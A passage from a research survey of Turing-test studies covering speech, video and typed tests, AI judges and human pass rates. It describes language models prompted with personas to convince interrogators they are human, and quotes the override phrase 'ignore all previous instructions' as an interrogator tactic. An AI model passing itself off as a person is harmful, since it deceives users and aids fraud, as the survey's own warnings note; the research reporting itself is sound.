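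Most of the design choices helped the machines. Dropping interruptions made the human dialogues more like the machine ones, evening out the pauses hid slow replies, and the judges could not set traps. The sound of the recordings may have helped the judges, though, because the machine conversations all came from a professional studio and many of the human ones came from older collections. The results should therefore not be read as a precise measure of how human the systems sounded, but the gap is too large for differences in recording to explain easily.

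To find out why the systems failed, the researchers had people rate the recordings from 1 to 5 on 18 aspects of human-likeness. The machines came close to people in remembering what had been said, moving logically from one turn to the next, and pronunciation. They did badly at rhythm and stress, speaking too regularly or stressing the wrong words. They rarely hesitated, said "um" or audibly breathed. Their words expressed less emotion than a person's, and their voices expressed even less. They also agreed, apologised and thanked too much, and could congratulate a speaker effusively for planning to spend five days in Korea.

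In the pseudo-human dialogues, a synthetic voice read a fixed script. Judges took these dialogues for human about 36% of the time, against about 16% for the nine systems overall, which had to listen and reply. The systems' weakness was therefore partly in how they conversed, which a better voice wouldn't fix.

The recordings also contained much more evidence than the judges used. Nine general-purpose AI models judged worse than people, averaging 45% correct against 73%. But a model that the researchers trained on the ratings of human-likeness correctly classified 95% of the human dialogues and 97% of the machine ones. The total variation distance (see the previous section) between the two sets of recordings is therefore above 0.9. The model did about as well on recordings from sources that were not in its training data, including noisy telephone calls, so differences in studio sound probably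 account for little of its success.

### A one-minute video call

On 1 October 2026 Tavus, a San Francisco company that makes video avatars, announced a model called Griffin. Tavus described it in *Griffin* as the first model to pass "the real-time, video Turing test", because 48% of the people who talked to it on a video call thought they had talked to a real person. The test used a research preview, Griffin-Lite.

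DeepTech's *首个通过“视频图灵测试”的模型来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Tavus ran a video Turing test. Tavus recruited participants from an independent research platform and told them that they would spend a minute talking to another participant about what they most looked forward to this year. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about the other person, and only the last question asked whether they had suspected that the person was not real. Of the 54 people who spoke to the new system, 26 believed that they had spoken to a human. With Tavus's previous system, one caller in 41 (2.4%) did.

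The samples are small, but the improvement is too large to be luck. Griffin-Lite's true rate is plausibly between about 35% and 61%, and the older system's between 0.4% and 13%. Callers were about equally confident whether they guessed right (81%) or wrong (79%).

Calling this a pass is harder to defend. Tavus ran the study itself and included no control group of people who talked to a real human, so nobody can say how far Griffin-Lite fell short of a person. If 95% of callers would have accepted a real participant as real, the gap would be 47 points, and someone who judged as these callers did would correctly identify about 73% of an even mix of humans and machines. Comparing the 48% figure to a coin toss makes sense only when the interrogator knows that half the witnesses are machines or has to choose between two witnesses.

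Tavus had also told its callers to expect a person. Unlike Turing's interrogators, they were not trying to find a machine, and they spent the minute talking about a pleasant subject that Tavus had chosen. Video provides more evidence than text, but these callers had much less reason to look for it. Even so, 28 of the 54 noticed they were talking to a machine, and most of those 28 grew suspicious within the first 20 seconds.

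Timing probably explains much of the change from 2.4% to 48%. In the older Tavus system, one program turned the caller's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, another program read it aloud and a fourth animated a face. Each handover added delay and lost information, such as the tone of a sentence, and the system couldn't nod or murmur while the caller was still talking. Griffin takes in sound and video continuously and decides more than once a second whether to speak, listen, interject or stay silent.

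Griffin-Lite still lags behind people in some respects. VideoFDB is an Nvidia benchmark of face-to-face conversation, scored by a language model. Griffin-Lite scored 3.83 out of 5 on it for its own behaviour, and real people scored 3.92. The model scored higher than people on emotional rapport (4.40 to 4.14) but lower on the appropriateness of its non-verbal signals (2.83 to 3.18). Its median response time was about 1.9 seconds, roughly twice a person's.

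In *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (Nautilus, 2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth takes the claim about Griffin to be that people can't tell it from a real person, and warns of fraud and the collapse of trust. That claim overstates the experiment's result, because more than half of the callers could tell. His warning still applies, since a system that fooled only half of all callers would be useful to a fraudster. Tavus has limited Griffin-Lite to a small group of trusted testers, saying that people could mistake it for a person. This makes it difficult for outsiders to repeat the study with a proper control.

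### Six tests of language and vision

Voice and video change how the machine presents itself, but a test can also examine whether it perceives things as people do, which is closer to what Harnad wanted to know. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks. They ran 72,191 "Turing-like" trials with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. In each trial, a judge saw one answer or one conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine. The study first appeared as a preprint in 2022, and many of the systems in it are old.

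| Task | People taken for human | Machines taken for human | Gap, human judges | Gap, trained AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a caption for an image | 67% | 54% | 13 | 55 |
| Giving a word associated with another word | 58% | 53% | 5 | Larger than for humans |
| Conversation of up to 24 messages | 66% | 53% | 13 | 32 |
| Naming the main colour of an image | 55% | 39% | 16 | Smaller than for humans |
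| Naming three things in an image | 53% | 37% | 16 | 62 |
| Moving the eyes over an image | 63% | 50% | 13 | 59 |

The gap is the difference in percentage points between the two preceding columns, or the same difference for an AI judge. It equals P(A) − Q(A) from the previous section, so the total variation distance between the human and machine answers is at least this large. The gap was small for human judges in every task. Individual systems varied a good deal around the averages. For example, an object-recognition system called Detectron fooled judges 49% of the time, and the next best system 35%.

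The judges' limits explain part of this. The eye-movement task is the clearest case, because hardly anybody has ever had to judge where another person's eyes would go in a photograph. As a check, Zhang and colleagues laid the same eye movements over the wrong pictures, and judges did no better than chance. They did notice 82% of the time when the eyes stayed fixed on one random spot. A machine may therefore pass this test only because the judges didn't know what to look for.

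Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples beat human judges at most of the tasks, which shows that human and machine responses differed detectably, though the conversation classifier saw only single sentences. Training accounts for some of the classifiers' lead. When the researchers gave the classifier only as many labelled examples as human judges had received in a feedback session, people did better than the classifier on captions and equally well on conversation, but the classifier stayed ahead on word association, object naming and eye movements.

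One general model, ChatGPT-4o, attempted all six tasks without special training. Its score on each task is the average of the judges' accuracy on human answers and their accuracy on the model's, so a perfect imitator would score 0.5 and an obvious machine 1.0. ChatGPT-4o scored between 0.44, for naming objects, and 0.56, for eye movements. A score under 0.5 means that judges called the model's answers human more often than they did real people's answers. A single system can therefore produce human-looking answers to questions about pictures, but this falls well short of T3, because the model only had to describe or mark a still image and never had to act on what it saw.

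The researchers also ran a live typed test in the three-party form, with a very different result. Judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 and identified them correctly every time, even when the human witness was trying to imitate a machine. They asked about age and family, or raised technical points of chemistry that a layperson wouldn't know, and some of the model's replies were refusals that identified it as an AI. The timing and length of its replies also helped judges recognise it, despite attempts to disguise them. In a follow-up with 28 people, which used Llama 3 with its safeguards switched off, judges made some mistakes but improved as the conversation went on. GPT-3.5 was weaker than the models that have since done well in typed tests, but the contrast within one study shows how much a test loses when judges only observe, a weakness the speech test shared.

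### How much text hides, and how fast the gap is closing

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports the typed experiment most like the speech test. Each participant chatted for five minutes with a single witness.

| Test | Channel | People taken for human | Machines taken for human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Live typed chat, five minutes | 67% | 54% | 13 |
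| Nine speech systems | Recorded speech, under a minute | 70% | 16% | 54 |
| Older Tavus system | Live video, one minute | Not measured | 2% | Unknown |
| Griffin-Lite | Live video, one minute | Not measured | 48% | Unknown |

The speech figures pool both languages. The pooled figure for people is almost the same as the figure for Chinese alone, which suggests that most of the judgments were of Chinese dialogues. Even so, the gap in speech is about four times the gap in text. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, was taken for human 22% of the time in the typed test, more often than the nine speech systems were on average. Those nine included GPT-4o, which is a better conversationalist than ELIZA, so having to speak evidently makes it much harder for a machine to pass as human.

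Sound can't explain the whole difference, though. Instructions to adopt a personality doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in Jones and Bergen's typed test. The speech systems received a role or a brief request to sound human. Their formality and eagerness to agree would have shown in a typed transcript too, so better instructions might have closed part of the gap without changing the voice. The judges and the length of the conversations also differed between the two tests.

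Typing mainly hides timing, intonation and visible reactions. In a test of thinking, a flat voice is incidental, but a listener could reasonably take a cheerful tone in response to bad news as a sign that the speaker hasn't understood. The speech test counts both against the machine, and its overall score doesn't distinguish them.

There isn't yet enough evidence to estimate how fast the gap is closing. In recordings made in 2025, the best speech system passed for human in 31% of cases. A year later Griffin-Lite reached 48% with a face as well as a voice, but its callers expected a person. The two Tavus results are more comparable because they come from one procedure. Tavus says it released the rendering model used in the older system on 10 September 2026, only three weeks before Griffin. The improvement between the two results reflects a change of design more than three weeks of progress,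 but it shows that the large deficit in voice and video can shrink quickly once a system stops waiting for its turn to speak.

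## Results of the text-only test with language models

Machines are still bad at passing for people in speech, and the callers in the one strong video result weren't looking for a machine. But in typed conversation, interrogators who know that one of their two witnesses is a machine, and are trying to find it, now pick the machine as the human about as often as they pick the person, and for some models more often. The best evidence is the three-party test that Jones and Bergen published in May 2026.

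### Design and win rates

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Games lasted up to five minutes, and 1,023 remained after exclusions. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data.

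The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. All three language models received the rules of the game, some recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt, which told them what kind of person to play. The win rates were as follows.

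| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Online participants | All games | Number of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

When the models were given the persona prompt, interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in almost three games out of four, and LLaMa in slightly more than half. According to Jones and Bergen, interrogators in earlier three-party tests had correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

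### Why a score near 50% needs the ELIZA check

A machine will win about half its games if it imitates people perfectly or if the interrogators are bored and click at random to get through a paid task. A win rate near 50% therefore means little without evidence that the interrogators were trying and that the test gave them a fair chance to tell machine from human.

If interrogators had guessed at random, ELIZA would have won about half its games. It won 23%, so interrogators picked the person in 77% of games when the machine was weak enough.

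ELIZA's score also limits how many verdicts could have been random guesses. If every attentive interrogator spots ELIZA, all its wins come from guesses. Half of random guesses pick the machine as the human, so a 23% win rate means that at most 46% of verdicts were guesses. Guessing pulls every win rate towards 50% and could hide a real ability to detect the better models, but the effect here is small. Among the undergraduates, LLaMa with the persona prompt had a 45% win rate and ELIZA 18%. Removing as many guesses as ELIZA's score allows would lower LLaMa's rate only to 43%. Some of ELIZA's wins weren't guesses, because a few interrogators chose it for being sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

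The check is coarse, though, because an interrogator who notices ELIZA's habit of turning statements into questions may still miss subtler signs of a machine. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, which is easier to achieve with few games. LLaMa's 45% win rate among undergraduates comes from 108 games, so the true rate could be as low as 36%.

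GPT-4.5's result doesn't have this weakness, because random guessing would not produce a win rate of 73%. With 254 games, the true rate is unlikely to be below 67%.

### Undergraduates and online participants

Every machine did worse against the undergraduates, who were right in 61% of their games, than against the online participants, who were right in 47%. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on what they had in common, such as campus lunch spots and the latest slang. This is plausible but probably isn't the whole explanation, because the students did better with almost every kind of question, including kinds unrelated to campus. The students also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while the online participants more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo.

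The machine's persona, a 19-year-old, may also have mattered. The undergraduates were 21 on average, so interrogators were comparing the machine with people who wrote much as it did. The online participants were 39 on average, and an interrogator who associates slang and missing punctuation with humans might well have picked the machine as the human over a middle-aged person who writes in full sentences.

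Even though the students shared a campus, they chose GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt over a fellow student in 69% of games.

### What the interrogators asked

The interrogators rarely set tasks like those in Turing's examples. In 61% of games they made small talk about the witness's day, job or personal details, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they simply asked whether the witness was human, and in 13% they asked about its immediate situation, such as the weather or the game's interface. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because a game could involve several strategies.)

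The interrogators who were right most often had typed something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or had tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a language model drop its instructions. Few people tried either tactic, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether they worked or whether people who think of them are better interrogators in general.

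Asking about the weather was among the least useful strategies, possibly because of the model's prompt. The prompt included a location and an instruction to make an educated guess about anything it would be implausible not to know, with the weather as the example. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reprints it in full.

The stated reasons that most often accompanied a correct verdict were the witness's ignorance and the way the witness handled questions, such as always answering with another question. Many interrogators gave no reason except that they could "just tell".

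### How much the persona prompt explains

The persona prompt that doubled GPT-4.5's win rate described a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and doesn't try very hard to seem human. The model had to keep most replies under five words, leave out full stops at the end of sentences and apostrophes in contractions, and not have, or pretend to have, wide knowledge of the world. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models.

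One could object that the researchers did the imitating, because they worked out what interrogators judge to be human and put it in the instructions the model followed.

Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and that ELIZA also follows rules that a person wrote. A model with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as revealing that it is an AI. They add that further training could produce the same behaviour without a prompt, which wouldn't change the conclusion much. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones describes the test as "a game about lying for the models", and on that view a prompt that tells the model to lie only explains the rules.

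This is a good answer if the question is whether a machine can pass, because the program and its instructions together make up the machine that passed. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4.5 knows how to seem human, because the model lost most of its games with the shorter prompt, which also told it that it was in a Turing test and had to appear human. Jones and Bergen concede that this result is significant, because it suggests that even very capable models can't easily work out for themselves which behaviour will seem human.

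They also argue that a model can't win by superficial tricks alone, since in a three-party test it has to seem more human than the actual person at least half the time. This doesn't follow, because if interrogators judge by style, a machine with the expected style can beat a person who lacks it, however shallow the style is. A test in Finland is an example.

### A test in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report a three-party test that they ran in Finnish in May 2026. They expected the machine to fail because models learn from much less Finnish text than English text, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language. Earlier studies had also found majority Finns hard to imitate, even for people who had grown up in Finland as the children of Somali immigrants.

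The researchers had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own prompt by describing the experiment and asking for instructions that would make a language model a credible imitator. It suggested playing a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes briefly, leaves some sentences unfinished, forgets details and avoids lists and balanced arguments. This is close to what Jones and Bergen had arrived at by experiment, so a newer model could evidently work out what seems human when asked. The researchers added one instruction, to match the length of the human witness's answer, which removed a cue that might have helped the judges.

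Of 66 people who registered, 36 completed the test. Each played judge and witness at once. Judges had to ask both a person and the model at least three questions, with no time limit. Seventeen judges (47%) identified the person correctly, 16 (44%) mistook the model for the person, and the other three had so little confidence that the researchers counted them as undecided.

The model passed by the researchers' preregistered criterion, but that criterion is lenient with so few games. Judges would have had to be right about twice as often as wrong for the difference to be significant. The test also included no weak machine like ELIZA, so the final verdicts alone can't show that the judges could detect a machine at all.

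Segersven and Henttonen sorted all 178 judgments made after individual questions by the kind of evidence the judge relied on, and scored each kind from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 for chance. Judgments based on what the judge knew about the limits and habits of AI scored 0.29, and those based on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, scored 0.14. Judgments based on language scored −0.35, which is worse than chance.

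Colloquial Finnish was the main cue that misled judges. Sixteen judges cited it as a sign of a human in 23 judgments, of which two were right and 15 wrong. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness suggested exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18, and the other said in casual Finnish not to worry so much about what people think. The judge chose the casual answer, citing a missing comma and a slangy verb, but the human had written the Bitcoin answer. In earlier studies of this kind, where people posed as members of a group they didn't belong to, language had been the most reliable way to identify them.

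### Longer games

A longer game should in principle give an interrogator more evidence than a five-minute one, so Jones and Bergen ran a third preregistered study in which every game lasted 15 minutes and nobody could end it early. The study had 205 online participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

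LLaMa's 56% matches its overall result in the five-minute games, which included undergraduates as well as online participants. Among online participants alone, LLaMa had won 65% of the five-minute games and ELIZA 27%, so both dropped by about ten points in the longer games. Either drop could be luck, but together they suggest that the extra time helped interrogators a little, though not enough for them to do better than chance against the two language models.

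Other evidence also points to a small effect. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people who read conversations became slightly better at recognising the machine's side as the conversations grew longer, and the best language models seemed less human in conversations of 48 entries than of 24. The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the median judge asked only five questions, so these games are weak evidence about long conversations. Jones and Bergen suggest trying games of an hour or more, which would also show how well a model could sustain a long-running fraud.

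### Interrogators with more knowledge

Most interrogators in these tests were ordinary people with no training, as Turing intended. The evidence on whether experts would do better is mixed. Jones and Bergen asked participants how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots, and neither consistently predicted accuracy in any of their studies. But Zhang and colleagues gave their language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers more accurately than other judges did. Judges who knew AI well also did better in the test of spoken conversation. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of individual people, concludes from the earlier evidence that a machine seems less human as its judge learns more ways to probe it.

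*Beyond pass or fail* suggests why knowledge might help only sometimes. In the study, 3,824 people saw one human and one machine answer to a question about a short story, such as why a character had lied. They identified the human answer fairly well when the machine was GPT-4 (a sensitivity of 1.10, where 0 is guessing) but barely better than chance when it was GPT-5 (0.27).

This was only partly because GPT-5 wrote more like a person. A simple statistical model using text features such as length and punctuation could still tell GPT-5's answers from people's 93% of the time, down from 98% for GPT-4. But the useful features had changed, and people still treated length as a sign of a machine, though only GPT-4's answers were longer than people's. They made little use of GPT-5's denser punctuation and lack of typing errors. When the task was to pick out the machine's answer, frequent chatbot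 users did better and relied on the features that were still useful. Experience therefore seems to help if it is recent, which may be why a general question about knowledge of AI predicts so little.

Knowing the human witness might help interrogators more than knowing about machines. In *Who are you?*, a language model imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of his or her messages, and friends and colleagues had to identify the real researcher. They chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, they chose between the system and a friend who was also imitating the researcher, and they preferred the system in seven. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and with 20 rounds the true rate of correct choices could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Each conversation also had a fixed topic, to prevent questions that friends would naturally ask, like "What did I give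 you for your birthday last year?"

Testing for expertise in a subject may work better. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

No one seems to have run a live three-party test in which trained interrogators face a current model. Jones and Bergen's participants got no feedback after each game, so they had little chance to learn. The researchers propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying for correct verdicts and letting interrogators practise with feedback.

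### Machines as judges

Hager and colleagues, who include Jones, gave AI judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked which witness in each pair was human. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% and GPT-5.5 in 76%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that estimates how likely a text is to have been produced by a language model, had the highest accuracy, 89%. Among the older models, GPT-5.1 reached 68% and Claude Opus 4.1 60%, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing.

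The persona prompt fooled the language models as well as the people.

| Judge | Correct, machines without persona prompt | Correct, machines with persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Human interrogators | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |

GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, so the persona prompt affected what readers notice in the writing of GPT-4.5 and LLaMa but left a statistical pattern in their word choice that a detector could still find. However, GPTZero was right about ELIZA in only 59% of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were always right about it, presumably because ELIZA is plainly a machine but doesn't write like a language model.

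These scores may overstate the AI judges' ability. The best judges are newer than the witnesses and may have seen similar output in training. Jones and Bergen had also put their transcripts online in April 2025. GPTZero was right 89% of the time when it compared two witnesses, but 77% when it classified one at a time.

The judges in this benchmark could only read, not ask questions, which is usually a disadvantage for people. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people who read transcripts were less accurate than interrogators who asked the questions themselves, and so were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An AI judge might therefore do even better if it could ask its own questions.

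*When machines judge humanness* tested seven models as judges, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge put up to ten questions to a hidden witness, which was either a person or another language model. In 238 tests, the judges identified an AI witness as an AI only three times. On average, they gave AI witnesses a 0.88 probability of being human and gave human witnesses 0.78. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports three detections in 98 tests, perhaps because it counts only the tests with an AI witness.

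The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. The seven interrogators were older models than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each saw one witness at a time and never had to choose between two, so it could call nearly everyone human. They also asked mostly about feelings, memory and behaviour, and cited authentic personality and genuine emotion as the main reasons for their verdicts. Human interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games had little success with questions about human experience either.

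AI judges are improving quickly. In *Beyond pass or fail*, GPT-4 was wrong more often than right when it had to pick the human answer, because it took the longer answer for the human one. GPT-5 did far better than people at the same task (a sensitivity of 2.01), even though GPT-5 also wrote the AI answers it faced. Its explanations were less reliable than its verdicts. For example, they listed detail as a sign of AI, but its choices treated detail as a sign of a human.

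The machine witnesses in the published tests are older models than the best judges. The newest model with a published three-party result appears to be ChatGPT 5.2, in the Finnish test, and the machine witnesses in Hager and colleagues' benchmark are all GPT-4.5 or older. Newer witnesses may be harder to identify, and nobody has yet published a live test in which a judge as good as GPT-5.5 questions a witness of the same generation.

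## How often people pass, and what counts as passing

In Jones and Bergen's three-party test, a person lost whenever a machine won. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 73% of its games, so the people it played against won 27%. Anyone who sets a pass mark for machines should therefore also ask how many people would reach it.

### People's scores in a three-party test

A person's win rate depends on the opponent. In the preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people won 77% of their games against ELIZA and, when the models had the persona prompt, 44% against LLaMa and 27% against GPT-4.5. The researchers assigned opponents at random, so the machines account for most of the difference. The results for each machine add up to 544 wins for people in 1,023 games, or 53%.

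If a machine imitated people perfectly, producing every possible transcript exactly as often as the human witnesses do, the interrogator could only guess and would pick the person half the time. A human witness who played four such games would lose at least one of them 15 times out of 16. Against a machine with GPT-4.5's win rate, the same witness would lose all four about 28% of the time.

A person with an unusually vivid way of writing might win 60% of games against the perfect imitator. But the machine matches what people as a whole write, so the average over all human witnesses stays at 50%, and somebody else must win less than half. Once machines can imitate people this well, nobody can design a three-party test in which every person beats the machine more than half the time.

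This arithmetic holds only if the interrogator has to choose between the two witnesses. At the Royal Society in London in June 2014, where Eugene Goostman supposedly passed, judges could mark each witness as human, machine or "unsure". In *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, Warwick and Shah (2015), who organised the event, reprint a pair of conversations after which the judge marked both Goostman and the person as human, despite having been told that one of them was a machine.

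### People's scores in a two-party test

In a two-party test, the human pass rate doesn't depend on the machine in this mechanical way, and in principle every person could pass. In three large tests from 2023 and 2024, people fell far short of that.

| Test | Length of chat | People judged human | Machines judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public online test, 2023 | 5 minutes | 66% | 50% (best GPT-4 prompt) |
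| "Human or Not?", 2023 | 2 minutes | 73% | 40% (all bots) |
| Controlled study, 2024 | 5 minutes | 67% | 54% (GPT-4) |

The first row comes from *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), the middle row from *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), and the last from Jones and Bergen's follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. *Human or Not?* reports on an online game in which 1.5 million people made over 10 million guesses in a month. The models tested are long out of date, but the scores for people are still useful. Between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on real people were wrong.

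Jones and Bergen suggest that a person's score reflects what interrogators believe about machines. People were easy to recognise when chatbots were poor, and as interrogators come to think better of AI, they should suspect more people. This is plausible and fits the recorded-speech test, in which the machines were weak and judges recognised 87% of the English speakers. But the typed scores barely moved between 2023 and 2024, so they don't yet show a decline. The share of machines among the witnesses may matter too. In the 2024 study, about three in four interrogators were talking to a machine, so they had good reason to be suspicious.

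In Jannai and colleagues' game, how often players passed as human also varied with their manners. Partners recognised rude or vulgar players as human 86.7% of the time and very polite ones only 69.2% of the time. Rudeness helped the bots less. Partners took vulgar bots for human 48% of the time, compared with 40% for bots in general. The rude players were also better at identifying their partners, so they may have differed in ways other than manners.

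Many players pretended to be machines for fun, though the game did not reward it. They used phrases like "As an AI language model" and kept their spelling perfect. This doesn't explain why partners recognised people as human only 73% of the time, because partners still recognised 75% of the players who used such phrases. A common trick among the players most often mistaken for bots was to reuse replies that real bots had sent them in earlier games.

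### People taken for machines

The confederate effect occurs when a judge mistakes a real person for a machine. It is named after the "confederates", as the Loebner Prize calls its human witnesses, and it appeared at the first contest, in Boston in November 1991. Shieber (1994), a referee there, describes the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. Ten judges chatted with six programs and two people for about seven minutes each, and every witness kept to one topic. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, a human witness whose topic was Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no person could know so much about Shakespeare. Five judges took the winning program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", for a human.

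The scoring may have added to the errors. Judges ranked the witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between the computers and the people. The organisers had told them to expect at least two people, and equipment failures had left exactly two, so a judge who followed the instructions and put Clay on the computer side had to put a program on the human side. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that two judges had ignored the instructions and drawn the line after a single witness. He also counted only two judges who mistook a person for a computer, whereas Shieber counts three for Clay alone.

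At the 2003 contest, nine judges rated two people and eight programs on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant "definitely a machine" and 4 meant "probably a human". Shah and Henry report in *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction* that the two people averaged 3.67 and 3.87, higher than every program but below "probably a human". One judge gave the man a 1 and the winning program, Jabberwock, a 4.

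Shah and Henry then gave transcripts from the contest to 99 children and adults, each of whom read one conversation. In the man's chat with one judge, 19 of 31 readers took him for a machine. In his chat with another, only 4 of 25 did, while 19 thought the judge was the machine. The same man could seem human or mechanical depending on whom he was talking to. One child who took the man for a machine explained that he "knows a lot", which was also the judge's complaint about Clay.

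Warwick and Shah ran similar events in 2012, at Bletchley Park in England, and in 2014, and published many of the conversations in which judges guessed wrong. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* (2015) uses transcripts from the 2012 event. In 12 of 13 transcripts, the judge had taken a person for a machine, according to Science 2.0's *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. These are chosen examples, so the proportion is not an error rate, but they help show why judges make this mistake.

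One reason judges mistook humans for machines was that the organisers had asked the human witnesses, who were unpaid, not to reveal who they were. Warwick and Shah's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* reprints a chat in which a witness, asked for a name, replied "I do not have a name", and could not recall going to school or working for a living. The judge decided the witness was a machine. In 2014 another witness twice told a judge that they didn't know their own name. The judge took them for a machine, and took a program called JFred for a man. Both witnesses were probably trying to follow the rules.

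Other errors came from the judge's ignorance. Warwick himself was a witness in 2012, and none of his six interrogators judged him to be human. In one chat he alluded to Tom and Barbara from the British sitcom *The Good Life*, and the judge, who evidently didn't know the programme, marked him as definitely a machine. A teenage judge misidentified a grown man who talked about bands and films she didn't know. Both men were making ordinary conversation that would probably have convinced a judge of their own age and country.

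In Jones and Bergen's 2024 study, interrogators who mistook a person for an AI most often said that the witness seemed to be putting on a persona, was too informal or lacked personality. A person can fail by knowing too much or too little, or by being too bland or trying too hard, so no simple advice would let everyone pass.

Specialists make these mistakes too. Warwick and Shah point out that an Oxford philosophy professor and his students were right in five of nine tests in 2008, though the group later wrote in a journal that telling people from machines had been easy.

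The writer Brian Christian took part in the 2009 Loebner contest as a witness, and no judge mistook him for a computer. The contest named him the "Most Human Human". In Smithsonian magazine's *Man or Computer?* he explains that he filled his replies with personal details and paid as much attention to style as to content. Unlike most human witnesses, Christian had prepared, so a human pass rate partly measures how much the witnesses know about the game and how hard they try.

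### Men posing as women

Turing's original party game offers another way to measure people, because a man in it has to pass for something he isn't, as the machine does later. Adam, Hershberg and colleagues (2004), in *Testing the Turing Test*, ran a written version. Fourteen men and fourteen women answered the same 15 questions, the women truthfully and the men as if they were women. An assistant paired the answers, and ten female interrogators correctly picked out the man in 58% of the pairs.

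The researchers concluded that men "consistently failed the Turing test", which is too strong. Interrogators detected the men 58% of the time, so the men fooled them 42% of the time, not far from the 50% that perfect impostors would manage. The researchers had also chosen the questions that were best at exposing men, which made it harder for the men to pass.

The evidence that the interrogators beat chance is weak. Adam and colleagues report t(9) = 2.02 and p < 0.05. The t statistic is the gap between the interrogators' average score and 50%, relative to how much the ten interrogators' scores varied. For significance at the 5% level, it must exceed 1.83 in a one-sided test, which checks only whether interrogators do better than chance, or 2.26 in a two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction. The result is therefore significant only in a one-sided test, and Adam and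 colleagues don't say which test they used. Interrogators can score below 50%, as they did in the New Zealand experiment, so the two-sided test seems fairer, and it gives a p-value of about 0.07.

The sample of men was also small. Eight interrogators read the same 14 pairs, and technical difficulties limited the other two to 13 of them. All the interrogators spotted the man in one pair and none did in another, so a different group of 14 men might well have produced a different average. The New Zealand interrogators, who questioned the players live, were right in 43% of 37 games. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 59%, so the two experiments don't contradict each other.

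Adam and colleagues explain the 58% by suggesting that the game tests lying. People do slightly better than chance at detecting lies, and the interrogators did about as well. On this view, an interrogator might still catch a man who knew everything about women's lives, by sensing that he was lying.

The experiment can't show whether lying itself gave the men away or, more simply, they got details wrong. A follow-up could ask some of the women to invent false answers about their lives while still writing as women. If interrogators picked out those women as the men, the lying would be the cue. This matters for the machine version, where the machine always has to lie about what it is, while the human witness only has to be honest. Adam and colleagues would prefer an imitation that doesn't require cheating, and mention a tournament at the California Institute of Technology in which machines competed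 as interrogators as well as witnesses.

### Letting the machines judge

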